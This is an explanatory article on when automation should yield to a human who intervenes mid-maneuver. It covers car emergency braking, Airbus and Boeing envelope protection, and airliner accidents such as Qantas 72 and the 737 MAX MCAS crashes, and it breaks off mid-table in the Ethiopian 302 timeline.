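# When automation should yield to a human who intervenes mid-maneuver

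## What does it mean for automation to yield in mid-maneuver?

Automation yields in mid-maneuver when a person commands something different during an action and the machine stops or changes what it is doing in response. The machine may have started the action itself, or it may be continuing one that a person started long before. Examples of such actions include an airliner's autopilot climbing away from a runway, a car braking for a pedestrian, and an AI agent (a program that works through a computer task in many steps) rewriting a company's files. A human input that takes precedence over the automation is called an override. Designers of aircraft and cars have disagreed for decades about when a machine should yield, because the person who intervenes may have seen a danger that the sensors missed, or may be wrong.

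### A braking car and a startled driver

An emergency maneuver is braking or steering that an automated car begins by itself to avoid or soften an imminent collision. Suppose a car is travelling at 72 kilometers an hour (20 meters a second) when its sensors detect a stationary obstacle 30 meters ahead. The driver has not reacted, so the car brakes, slowing by 8 meters per second every second. At that rate it will stop after 2.5 seconds and 25 meters, five meters short of the obstacle. One second in, the driver, who was looking at a phone, feels the jolt, looks up and pulls the wheel left, toward a van alongside in the next lane.

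If the driver had asked for the left lane ten seconds earlier, the car could have let the van pass and then moved over. After a second of braking, it no longer has time to do that. The car is now moving at 12 meters a second, 14 meters from the obstacle, and needs 9 meters to stop. If the pull on the wheel makes the car release the brakes and the swerve fails to clear the obstacle, it hits at 43 kilometers an hour. If the pull only halves the braking and the car stays in its lane, it hits at about 20. Full braking or an early lane change would have avoided the crash, but partial braking followed by a partial lane change does not.

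The time available to resolve such a conflict depends on the vehicle. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, compared an airliner's collision-avoidance system, which alerts pilots 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach of another aircraft and allows them about five seconds to respond, with a car's collision warning, which may come only a few seconds before impact. Once automatic braking has begun, a driver who wants to correct it has to notice what the car is doing, judge it, choose a better action and carry it out within those few seconds. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, considered it unrealistic to rely on drivers to do this.

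The car has roughly six ways to respond to the pull on the wheel.

| Response | What the car does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | Releases the brakes and steers left | It strikes the van |
| Resist, then give way | Stiffens the wheel, and steers left only if the driver pulls harder | Panic can supply the extra force |
| Blend | Brakes less and steers part of the way | It may hit both the obstacle and the van |
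| Delay | Keeps braking briefly to see whether the driver persists | The chance of a useful swerve passes |
| Refuse | Brakes in a straight line whatever the driver does | The driver may have been right |
| Go to a safe state | Drops both plans and looks for a condition in which it can remain, once stopped, without causing further harm | There may be no such place within reach |

A system's arbitration is the rule it uses to choose between the two commands or combine them. A car with soft protection resists the human's command and then gives way, while a car with hard protection refuses the command, and the human cannot override that protection while it is active. Inagaki noted that drivers sometimes prefer soft protection, although it may not prevent every error. Blending the commands can also be unsafe, because the average of two sound plans can be an unsound one, as the collision at 20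 kilometers an hour shows.

### Who is pulling the wheel?

A sensor that measures only the force on the steering column may give the same reading for drivers in very different situations. One driver has seen in the mirror that a truck behind cannot stop in time, and that the "van" detected by the car's sensors is only a reflection. Another has not looked left at all. A third is drunk or has just woken up, and a fourth has knocked the wheel while reaching for a falling phone.

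An accidental command can cause automation to work against what the pilot is deliberately trying to do. In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300-600R approaching Nagoya unintentionally triggered the go-around mode, in which the aircraft abandons a landing and climbs. The autopilot began to raise the nose. The pilot still wanted to land and pushed the nose down, but did not follow the procedure for cancelling the mode. As Inagaki describes it, the autopilot treated the push only as a disturbance to cancel out, so it moved the stabilizer, the large surface on the tail, further toward a climb. The aircraft stalled and crashed.

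The kind of mistake the automation is correcting also matters. Inagaki separates errors of omission, in which a driver fails to do something necessary, from errors of commission, in which a driver does something inappropriate. Automatic braking corrects an omission by supplying the missing action. Stopping the driver from steering into the van corrects a commission by blocking something the driver is actively doing, which requires much more confidence in the sensors. The driver who looks up from the phone makes both errors about a second apart, so the designer has to decide separately how the car should handle the missing braking and the wrong steering.

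### Two errors

If the car follows the driver into the van, it has made the error of mistaken yielding, which is obeying an intervention that makes the outcome worse. Suppose instead that the left lane is empty and the brakes are too weak to stop the car in time. If the car holds its course against the driver's pull and hits the obstacle, it has made the error of mistaken refusal, which is resisting an intervention that would have made the outcome better. Both definitions depend on what would have happened otherwise, not on the driver's state of mind. If a drunk driver pulls the right way by luck, resisting that pull is still a mistaken refusal.

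Reducing mistaken yieldings tends to increase mistaken refusals, and vice versa. For example, a car might yield only when the driver pulls the wheel harder than some threshold. Drivers with a good reason may pull harder on average than drivers whose arms have jerked, but the groups overlap because a frightened person can pull very hard. If 60 of 100 interventions are right and 40 are wrong, a car with a low threshold might yield to 57 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones, which makes 3 mistaken refusals and 30 mistaken yieldings. With a high threshold, it might yield to 40 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, which makes 20 mistaken refusals and 10 mistaken yieldings.

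The heavy threshold produces fewer errors in total, 30 to 33, but the total means little unless the two kinds of crash are equally bad. With estimates of how likely and how harmful each error is, one can calculate which setting does better. Better evidence about which interventions are right can reduce both kinds of error, for instance from a sensor that reliably detects the van or a camera that shows where the driver was looking.

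### What the person knows

The case for yielding rests largely on the idea that the person may know something the machine does not. Whether they do at a given moment depends on their situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defined in 1995 as having three levels: perceiving the relevant things in the surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. A driver who looks up and sees an obstacle has reached the first level. They reach the second when they understand that the car is already braking for it, and the third when they foresee that the car will stop five meters short. A driver who sees the obstacle but doesn't realize the car is braking has good reason to swerve.

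People who have handed over control often lack the higher levels. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, proposed definitions that researchers and carmakers from Europe, North America and Japan had agreed on. A driver is in the loop when physically controlling the car and monitoring the situation, on the loop when monitoring without physical control, and out of the loop when not monitoring, even if physically controlling the car. A driver who grabs the wheel therefore gains physical control at once but may stay out of the loop until they understand the situation, and the override arrives during this interval. The group treats these states as parts of a continuum, which fits a driver who only partly understands the situation.

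The first evidence that being out of the loop harms performance came from aviation. Studies from the 1970s and 1980s, which Merat and colleagues review, found that pilots left out of the control loop were slower to detect changes in how the aircraft responded, and recovered less well, than pilots who had been flying by hand. In 2018, the group thought that many of the suspected effects in cars still needed to be confirmed on real roads.

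Startle can make a driver steer before deciding to. It is the bodily and emotional response to something abrupt, intense and apparently threatening, and it differs from surprise, which is the response to an event that contradicts what a person expected. Lightning is startling even when a storm was forecast, while a cockpit display that silently goes black is surprising but not very startling. The startle reflex typically comes within a tenth of a second and includes raised shoulders, bent elbows and curling fingers, which may well turn the wheel if the driver is holding it. The bodily disruption usually lasts one to three seconds, about as long as the whole braking maneuver.

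Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tested how startle and surprise relate to thinking. In a moving simulator, 26 professional pilots each flew eight scenarios, including an engine failure, a lightning strike and cargo that slid toward the tail, while doing a task with numbers they heard over a headset. Pilots who reported more startle processed the numbers more slowly, but surprise had no significant association with processing speed. The result bears only indirectly on mid-maneuver overrides, because the number task did not measure whether startled pilots move the controls the wrong way. Pilots also had instructions to put flying the aircraft first, so some of the slowing may reflect sensible priorities. Automatic braking probably both startles and surprises ordinary drivers, who,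 as Inagaki points out, will rarely have seen the system work and so have little idea what to expect.

A calm, attentive person can also be wrong about what the machine is doing. Most automation has several modes, in which the same input has different effects, and mode confusion means believing the system is in one mode when it is in another. In 1992 the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. They had not switched the selector to angles, so the flight computer applied their entry as a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses a little under 900 feet per minute. Inagaki reports that the crew did not notice until the last second, and the aircraft flew into a mountain. In a car, a driver who wrongly believes that automatic steering is on may let go of the wheel when nothing else is steering.

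How aware a driver should be depends on how the car is designed. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and step in unprompted. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must respond to a request to take over. At level 4, the car has to reach a safe state by itself if nobody responds. Automatic emergency braking can happen at any level, including in a car that a person is otherwise driving by hand.

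This changes how much weight a sudden pull on the wheel deserves as evidence. The level 2 driver is meant to be on the loop, and the design relies on the driver stepping in unprompted to keep the vehicle safe. At level 3, the design takes the driver out of the loop. Merat and colleagues suggest that monitoring at this level need only check that the driver is present and receptive, for instance awake and able to hear an alert. A driver can pass that check without knowing about the van.

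### Who has the last word?

Arguments about yielding easily confuse ability, authority, control and responsibility. Ability is having the skill, information and time to act well. Authority is permission, from the designer or the law, to give commands or take control. Control is the influence someone is actually exerting on the vehicle. Responsibility is the duty to act properly and the liability to blame afterward. A consistent design gives nobody more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A startled driver who can override the brakes but doesn't know what is in the next lane has more authority than ability for a second or two.

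The traditional answer always gives the human the last word. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, the NASA researcher Charles Billings (1991) started from the premise that the human operator bears the ultimate responsibility for safety and concluded that the human must be in command. The argument is partly about fairness, since it would be wrong to blame pilots for what they could not control, and partly about competence. Automation fails in ways its designers did not predict, and people can pick out a signal from noise, reason under uncertainty and deal with situations nobody foresaw. The human factors design standard of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives much the same two reasons for keeping the user in command and requires automation to allow a manual override.

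The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic likewise requires every driver to have the vehicle under control in all circumstances, and the guidelines of a Japanese government project on safer cars stated that drivers must be able to override an assistance system while it is acting. The principle has since spread to software in general. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, include "defer to people" among fourteen rules for designing AI and other automation. They argue that users are responsible for the results and must therefore be able to take full control. They drew the rules from a review of 120 articles and revised them with practitioners, but say the rules still need empirical testing.

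Inagaki disputes that the principle always serves safety, and argues that final authority should pass between human and machine according to the situation. Responsibility may justify giving someone authority, but it doesn't make them able to use it within two seconds. As a partial reconciliation, Inagaki would let a machine act without an order in an emergency if the operator had approved such life-saving actions beforehand. This works well for braking but helps less with the pull on the wheel, because the driver who agreed to automatic braking is now commanding something else, and the car has to give one of the two decisions priority.

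Billings had already allowed for some of this in the corollaries of human command, which include requirements that automated systems monitor the human, since people also fail unpredictably, and that each side know what the other intends. The braking car meets neither requirement if it measures only the force on the wheel. The principle of final authority also does not settle how hard or how long a person must push before the machine gives way, and Airbus and Boeing answered that question differently in their airliners.

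## How do Airbus and Boeing airliners limit what a pilot can command?

Airbus and Boeing both make fly-by-wire airliners, in which the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers that move the surfaces steering the aircraft. Software called envelope protection can block a command, or make it harder to give, if it would take the aircraft outside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and structural loads within which it flies safely. Airbus extended this protection to all the critical limits with the A320 in 1988 and made most of it hard, meaning that it blocks the command. Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, has mostly soft protection, which the pilot can override by pushing or pulling harder. In older aircraft, the forces on the control surfaces resist the pilot's hands, but nothing prevents a stall, excessive speed or too steep a bank, according to SKYbrary's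 *Flight Control Laws*.

Airbus and Boeing both let the pilot take over from the autopilot, which disconnects if the pilot moves the controls firmly enough. They differ in the flight-control software that remains active while the pilot flies by hand.

### A full pull in an Airbus

Suppose the pilot of an A320 pulls the sidestick, a short lever beside the seat, all the way back. In an older aircraft, this would have moved the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. In normal law, the A320's usual set of control rules, the pilot is instead requesting a load factor, as Airways describes. Load factor is the aircraft's lift divided by its weight, expressed in g. It is 1 g in level flight, and at 2.5 g everyone on board feels two and a half times as heavy. The computers move the elevator until the measured load factor matches the requested one. If the pilot lets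 go, they hold 1 g and trim the aircraft, so it roughly keeps its path.

With the flaps up, a pilot who pulls all the way back commands 2.5 g, but the aircraft can reach that only if it is flying fast enough. A wing makes more lift as its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, increases. Beyond a critical angle, the airflow breaks away and the wing stalls. Its maximum lift rises with the square of the speed. At 1.3 times the stall speed for level flight, the aircraft can therefore reach at most 1.3², or about 1.7 g. It needs about 1.6 times the stall speed to reach 2.5 g.

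At lower speeds, the protection against high angles of attack takes effect first. Past a threshold, the pilot uses the stick to command an angle of attack instead of a load factor, and full back stick commands an angle just short of the stall. The engines also go to full power automatically. A pilot who holds the stick fully back therefore gets nearly all the lift the wing can produce, without having to judge where the stall begins.

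If the pull continues, the nose stops rising at 30 degrees. Holding the stick fully to one side banks the aircraft to 67 degrees, where a level turn requires about 2.5 g. If the pilot releases the stick, the bank returns to 33 degrees.

These limits depend on working sensors and computers. According to Airbus, the protections survive any single failure, but certain combinations of failures can remove some or all of them. The aircraft then switches to alternate law or, after more serious failures, to direct law. In direct law, the stick's position directly sets that of the control surfaces, and the pilots have to trim by hand. The table gives the usual arrangement on the A320.

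| What the computers limit | Normal law | Alternate law | Direct law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | Stops just short of the stall | Nose drops as the stall nears, but the pilot can hold it up | Stall warning only |
| Load factor | 2.5 g to −1 g (2 g to 0 with flaps out) | Same as normal law | No limit |
| Pitch | 30° up, 15° down | No limit | No limit |
| Bank | 67° | No limit | No limit |
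| Speed | Nose rises above the maximum operating speed, and the pilot cannot hold it down | Nose rises, but the pilot can hold it down | Overspeed warning only |

In alternate law, an Airbus has soft protection against stalling and overspeed. The switch from normal law comes when the crew is already dealing with several failures, and the pilot then has to keep the limits in mind. Air France flight 447 stalled and fell into the Atlantic in 2009 after dropping out of normal law. Since 2020, Airbus has been upgrading its fly-by-wire aircraft so that more alerts and protections remain in alternate law.

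### The same pull in a Boeing 777

A 777 pilot pulls a conventional control column, but the column is also connected to computers. Bartley (2001), a Boeing engineer, explains in *Boeing B-777* that a given pull produces a given rate of pitch at low speed and a given load factor at high speed. The computers also keep the aircraft near a reference speed the pilot has set, lowering the nose if the aircraft slows down and raising it if the aircraft speeds up, as a conventional aircraft tends to do.

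As the 777 slows toward a stall, the column becomes much heavier and a stick shaker rattles it. A pilot who keeps pulling hard enough can still stall the aircraft. Past about 35 degrees of bank, a motor turns the wheel back toward level, but the pilot can hold a steeper bank by pushing harder than the motor. The 777 does not cap load factor. At 2.5 g, the pilot feels a heavier column but gets no specific warning, according to *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), a report for the US pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association.

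Pilots can also turn these functions off with a guarded switch on the overhead panel, which disconnects the main flight computers and puts the aircraft in direct mode, where the column controls the surfaces without them. If enough failures occur, the aircraft enters secondary mode automatically and loses its envelope protection, much as an Airbus does in alternate law. The newer 787 follows the same approach, although a pilot writing in Air Facts describes its protections as similar but not identical to the 777's.

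The type of control may have influenced the choice between hard and soft limits. Rogers cites unpublished research by Boeing and the research company Calspan suggesting that rising force does not work well as a warning on a control that moves only a short distance. If so, Airbus may have had little choice but to use hard limits once it had chosen a sidestick. The 777's column also moves when the autopilot is flying, so the crew can see and feel what the autopilot is doing. This partly meets Billings's requirement that human and machine each know what the other intends.

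### Does one obey and the other refuse?

Airbus and Boeing differ less in their own statements than in the summary pilots sometimes give, that a Boeing carries out every command and an Airbus does not. Airbus writes that its protections exist to "allow the best aircraft performance and control authority" while reducing the risk of losing control or damaging the aircraft. Bartley writes that on the 777 "none of these features limit the action of the pilot", and distinguishes envelope protection, which deters the pilot from exceeding a limit, from envelope limiting, which prevents it. Flight Deck Friend's *Airbus vs Boeing Differences in Design Philosophy* quotes a Boeing statement that "the pilot is the final authority for the operation of the aeroplane", but notes that Airbus also holds pilots ultimately responsible for safety.

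Airbus and Boeing airliners both carry out some pilot commands in full and limit others. Inside the flight envelope, an Airbus carries out a full pull on the sidestick at once, with no extra resistance. The Boeing 777's computers also interpret the pilot's inputs, and they impose some hard limits. Bartley notes that the pilot cannot set the reference speed below a fixed minimum, but can still fly slower by holding the column back. Rogers found that thrust was also limited on lighter versions of the 777-200. The airline had ordered their engines at a lower power rating, and the crew could not use the engines' full capability even in an emergency. On the McDonnell Douglas MD-90, by contrast, pilots could get extra thrust by pushing the throttles through a bar.

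Airbus crews can force the aircraft into alternate law by switching off some of the units that supply its air data, but they have no single switch like the 777's. Rogers argues that pilots need a way to override such systems because designers can never predict every contingency.

### Escaping from a mountain

The difference matters most when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground. A ground-proximity warning gives the crew between about 5 and 60 seconds, depending on the equipment. In a conventional airliner, the pilot applies full thrust, raises the nose at about 3 degrees per second to between 15 and 20 degrees, and then tries to hold it at the angle where the stick shaker just begins to operate. Raising the nose too fast can stall or overstress the aircraft, and raising it too slowly wastes height. In 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, with its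 speed brakes still extended. The accident report, quoted by Rogers, found that if the crew had held the stick-shaker angle perfectly, the aircraft could have been climbing 300 feet above the point of impact.

An Airbus pilot has less to judge than a Boeing 777 pilot. Under Airbus's procedure, the pilot pulls the stick fully back and applies full thrust. The speed brakes retract automatically, and the computers bring the aircraft to the highest load factor or angle of attack the software allows. Under the procedure Boeing recommended at the time, a 777 pilot applied full thrust, leveled the wings, raised the nose to 20 degrees and checked that the speed brakes were in. The stick shaker and a mark on the display indicated how much further the nose could rise.

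Rogers's committee compared an A330-200 at Toulouse and a 777-300 at Seattle in flight. Neither aircraft had a distinct advantage when the pilots made a set input, but when they had to reach and hold a target, they got there sooner and more consistently in the A330. The 777 could pitch faster and reach higher g, which shortened the time spent below the starting altitude but did not necessarily reduce the height lost. Both were easier to handle in the maneuver than conventional aircraft. The 777 did better when its pilots pulled up briskly than when they followed the 3-degrees-per-second rule.

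The evaluation team nonetheless preferred the 777's soft limits. The report describes this as a subjective judgment, based on the possibility that a pilot might need performance the designers had not allowed for. The test is limited evidence for either side because the pilots knew they were about to pull up and were not startled by a warning in cloud. A startled crew might benefit even more from a procedure that requires no fine judgment, but the test did not measure this.

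The strongest argument for the hard limit is that it lets a pilot give a maximum command without hesitating. An aircraft descending at 2,200 feet per minute loses about 37 feet every second. Aviation Today reported that only 100 feet separates survival from death in most crashes of this kind, so three seconds of hesitation could use up the whole margin. But pilots get this benefit only if they trust the protection. Before the committee's report, no US airline flying these Airbuses used the full pull, because none thought it prudent. United Airlines changed its procedure because of the tests.

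### When would more than 2.5 g help?

Regulations require a 50 percent margin above the 2.5 g limit, so the structure must withstand about 3.8 g without failing, although it may bend permanently. Rogers argues that a pilot who would otherwise hit the ground should be able to use this margin, since "structural integrity is more severely compromised by terrain impact".

The reserve does not help at approach speeds, because the wing stalls before it reaches even 2.5 g. The reserve matters in a fast, steep dive. If speed stays constant and the extra g arrives instantly, an aircraft pulling out of a dive loses a height of (V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)], where V is the speed, g gravitational acceleration, n the load factor and γ the angle of the dive. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 350 knots loses about 930 feet at 2.5 g and about 510 feet at 3.8 g, a difference of about 420 feet that could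 keep it from hitting the ground.

Rogers describes a simulator example in which a Boeing 727 recovered from a severe upset at a peak of 3.5 to 4 g. It lost more than 5,000 feet and leveled off less than 5,000 feet above the ground. With a 2.5 g limit, it would have lost more height.

The report also considers whether an airliner could pull more g when it is lighter. An A320 weighing 169,750 pounds at takeoff needs about 424,000 pounds of lift to pull 2.5 g, or 637,000 pounds (3.8 g) with the 50 percent margin. Once it has burned fuel and weighs 130,000 pounds, 637,000 pounds of lift would produce 4.9 g. An Airbus engineer told Rogers that no analysis supported that figure. Caution is warranted because an engine mount carries the same engine throughout the flight, so 4.9 g loads it more heavily than 3.8 g even though the wings lift no more.

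Rogers's committee wanted to combine the designs by keeping the hard limits for ordinary use and giving the pilot a way to override them. In Aviation Today, Rogers suggested a button on the sidestick that would raise the limit by half a g with each of two presses. John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, replied that the extra half g could turn the beginning of a stall into a full one, and that there were no data for writing procedures or training pilots.

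The objection about stalling is weaker than it sounds, because a stall depends on angle of attack, and a button that raised only the g limit could leave the stall protection working. The objection about training is harder to answer. Airline pilots rarely exceed 1.25 g and experience nothing close to 2.5 g in training, so few would know from experience when to press the button or how the aircraft would feel afterward. Pressing it by mistake might do no harm near the ground, but it could break the aircraft if the pilot panicked and pulled back at high speed.

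### China Airlines 006

The pilots' main example is a Boeing 747SP that dived from 41,000 feet over the Pacific in February 1985 and recovered. According to the *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, the outer engine on the right wing lost power first. The autopilot could not use the rudder, so it used the ailerons and spoilers on the wings to try to keep them level. The captain did not apply rudder either. The aircraft slowed, the autopilot reached the limit of its control, and the right wing began to drop. By the time the captain had disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose by hand, the aircraft was going out of control. It rolled completely over and pitched almost 70 degrees nose-down.

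The flight recorder showed peaks of 4.8 g at about 30,500 feet and 5.1 g at about 19,100 feet. The captain regained steady flight at 9,500 feet and landed at San Francisco. Large parts of the tail had broken off, but only two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured. A hard 2.5 g limit would have kept both pull-ups below those loads.

The case shows that an airliner can survive twice its design limit, but not that the crew needed 5 g to recover. The captain was in cloud, did not know which way up the aircraft was, and regained control only after leaving the cloud at about 11,000 feet and seeing the horizon. After the hardest pull, the recorded speed dropped as low as 54 knots, far below the stall speed of about 155, so the captain probably pulled harder than necessary. The aircraft was also still high at the second peak. By the same simplified formula, pulling out of a 60-degree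 dive at 500 knots takes about 6,400 feet at 2.5 g, which would have been survivable from 19,000 feet.

Lauber replied that an Airbus would not have entered the dive, because its protection system would have disconnected the altitude hold as the speed fell and let the aircraft descend to keep its speed. He said Airbus designed the system to prevent situations in which a pilot needs more than 2.5 g.

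This is a good answer for China Airlines 006, where the trouble built up over minutes while the crew and the autopilot held altitude. It is less convincing for an upset caused by something outside the aircraft, such as the wake of a larger one. Rogers pointed out that Airbus had also programmed a special law for abnormal attitudes, which implies its engineers expected an aircraft to leave the envelope occasionally. Lauber conceded that the designers had probably not foreseen every circumstance, but thought the protections should address the most common fatal accidents.

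### The accident record

The accident record supports envelope protection, but it provides little evidence on whether the protection should be hard. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations. Generation 3 has electronic displays and computerized navigation, and generation 4 adds fly-by-wire and envelope protection. The rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight is 91 percent lower in generation 4 than in generation 3. From 2016 through 2025, generation 4 had no such accidents, while generation 3 had about 0.06 per million flights.

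Luck is unlikely to explain generation 4's good record. Generation 4 jets made about 21 million flights in 2025, and at generation 3's rate that many flights would produce a little more than one fatal loss of control a year. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of hard protection. One reason is that generation 4 also includes the 777 and 787, along with jets from Embraer and other makers, so its record partly reflects soft protection.

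Generation 4 aircraft are also newer on average, and airlines may fly them on different routes with differently trained crews. Airbus attributes part of the long decline in accidents to regulation, training and safety culture. Generation 3 also includes older Airbus designs such as the A300-600, the type that crashed at Nagoya after the pilot and the autopilot worked against each other.

The results also depend on how accidents are classified and which ones are included. Airbus does not count an accident as loss of control if a system failure was the primary cause, so a crash in which faulty protection forced the nose down could end up in another category. The analysis excludes suicides and the June 2025 crash of an Air India 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators have not yet established the cause of that crash. Its ten-year window also begins after the crash of Air France 447.

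A fairer test would compare Airbus and Boeing fly-by-wire aircraft of similar age on similar routes, but there may be too few accidents to compare. Airbus aircraft made 79 percent of generation 4 flights in 2025, and all other makers' aircraft together made about 4.4 million. Even at generation 3's rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents, that many flights a year would produce about one such accident every four years, so a decade without any would be weak evidence about which kind of protection is safer.

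## What happened when aircraft acted against pilots who were right?

Pilots have several times had to fight their aircraft's software even though they were right about what the aircraft should do. In most of these cases, the software was using a false angle-of-attack reading. The usual sensor is a small vane on the side of the nose that swings to line up with the airflow, and ice, a bird or an electronic fault can make its reading wrong. If the reading is too high, the software lowers the nose of an aircraft that is nowhere near a stall. The pilot then has to pull back to stay level, which is the command that stall protection is designed to limit.

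### Qantas 72: one bad source out of three

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. It had three air data units, each with its own angle-of-attack sensor. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that unit 1 began mixing brief false values with correct ones at 04:40:26 UTC. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, and the captain took manual control. Warnings that the aircraft was flying too slowly and too fast then sounded repeatedly. The captain's airspeed display was fluctuating, so the captain flew by the other instruments, which were steady.

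At 04:42:27, the nose suddenly dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain immediately pulled back on the sidestick, but it had no effect on pitch for about 1.8 seconds. The aircraft then responded normally, but it had lost 690 feet by the time it began climbing back. Less than three minutes later, it dived again. The sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds, and the aircraft lost 400 feet. The first dive threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

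The flight computers compared the three angles 25 times a second. If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the middle value, the computers used the last good angle for 1.2 seconds, then the average of sensors 1 and 2 for one cycle, without checking it against sensor 3. A false value would normally have gone by then, but on this flight a second one was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended. Sensor 1 gave 50.6 degrees and sensor 2 gave the true value of 2.3, so the computers used an average of about 26 degrees, far above the stall angle.

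In response, stall protection moved the elevator 4 degrees nose-down, and a correction for pitching up at high speed added 6 more. The computers also limited how fast the angle they used could change. This limit was meant to smooth out sudden errors, but here it slowed the return to the true value and prolonged the dive. If unit 1 had given a false angle continuously for more than a second, the computers would have rejected its air data for the rest of the flight, so a complete failure of the sensor would have been safer than an intermittent one.

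Using the middle of the three angles would have given 2.3 degrees and prevented the dive. Airbus had avoided this method because sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both can be wrong in the same direction, which makes the middle value wrong even if the left sensor is right.

The ATSB found no other case of this failure in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, and thought a worse outcome very unlikely. Below 500 feet, stall protection acted only if the angle-of-attack reading stayed high for two seconds, by which time the computers would have rejected the faulty unit. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing.

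Eight days after the accident, Airbus told A330 crews to switch off a unit that showed this kind of fault. It later rewrote the software, removing the 1.2-second memory and adding a check that rejects a sensor whose readings keep jumping.

### Lufthansa 1829: two frozen sensors outvote a good one

Comparing sensors works only if most of them are right. On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 left Bilbao for Munich with 109 passengers. Eight minutes later, one angle-of-attack sensor stuck at 4.2 degrees, and a minute after that a second stuck at 4.6, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*. The third sensor was still working, but the system rejected it because its readings didn't match the other two, as AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014, loss of 4000 feet* explains.

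An angle of 4 or 5 degrees is harmless at low speed. But as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, its wing stalls at a smaller angle, so the protection has to act at a smaller angle too. As the A321 climbed, its Mach number (its speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) rose, which lowered the threshold toward the frozen readings. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) from the BFU, Germany's accident investigators, the copilot noticed something odd on the airspeed scale shortly before 31,000 feet and disengaged the autopilot. The aircraft began to descend.

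Lowering the nose normally reduces the angle of attack until the protection no longer needs to act. Because the sensors were frozen, the measured angle stayed the same however far the nose dropped. Any speed gained in the descent could only lower the threshold further.

BFU found that normal sidestick inputs could not stop the protection. The crew stopped the descent after losing about 4,000 feet in about a minute, but the captain then had to hold the stick well back to stay level. After messaging maintenance staff on the ground, the crew switched off air data unit 2. SKYbrary's *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* quotes a passage of the investigation saying that this put the aircraft into alternate law and ended the hard protection, because the computers had already rejected unit 3. The crew could then use the autopilot again, and they landed in Munich with nobody hurt.

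The pilots regained full authority only by switching off a unit that the aircraft still treated as healthy, which left the computers with too little data to run the protection. Nothing they could do with the sidestick would have had the same effect. On 8 December 2014, Airbus warned all A320-family operators that two or three sensors blocked at the same angle could trigger the protection as the Mach number rose. The European regulator required a procedure for switching off two of the three air data units, and later ordered airlines to replace a type of sensor that was more prone to the problem.

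Frozen sensors can also stop a protection from acting when the pilots need it. In November 2008, an A320 on a check flight near Perpignan, France, climbed to about 32,000 feet with water inside two of its angle-of-attack sensors. Flight Safety Foundation reports that the water had entered when the aircraft was rinsed three days earlier, then froze and locked the vanes in place. The crew later slowed the aircraft at low altitude to test the stall protection. The two frozen sensors still showed a normal cruising angle, so the protection did not prevent the stall, and all seven people on board died.

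### MCAS: a correction that kept coming back

The Boeing 737 MAX has conventional controls, without the computer-run envelope protection of the 777. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft's handling near a stall meet certification rules. MCAS used the angle of attack from a single sensor. When that angle was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS turned the stabilizer nose-down for up to about nine seconds.

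Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the thumb switches on the control wheel, which trim the stabilizer electrically. If the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again. Pulling back on the column stops other automatic nose-down trim on a 737, but it did not stop MCAS.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times with the thumb switches. He then handed control to the first officer, who used shorter bursts of trim that did not fully undo each push. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

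Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, found in its *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) that Boeing had not disclosed MCAS and that the aircraft had had similar trouble on its previous flight. That flight's crew turned off the stabilizer's electric motor with two cutout switches and continued to Jakarta. Their maintenance log entry was incomplete, and the fault remained.

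Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, about six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa. The timeline below follows *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigators (EAIB). On the stabilizer's scale, 4 units is neutral and lower settings push the nose down.

| Time (UTC) | What the automation did | What the pilots did | Stabilizer, in units |
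|---|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | The left sensor's reading began jumping, soon reaching 74.5° against about 15° on the right, and the captain's stick shaker started | Lowered the nose from 15° to about 7–8° | About 5.6 |
| 05:40:00 | MCAS trimmed nose-down for 9 seconds | The captain pulled with about 90 pounds of force | 4.6 to 2.1 |
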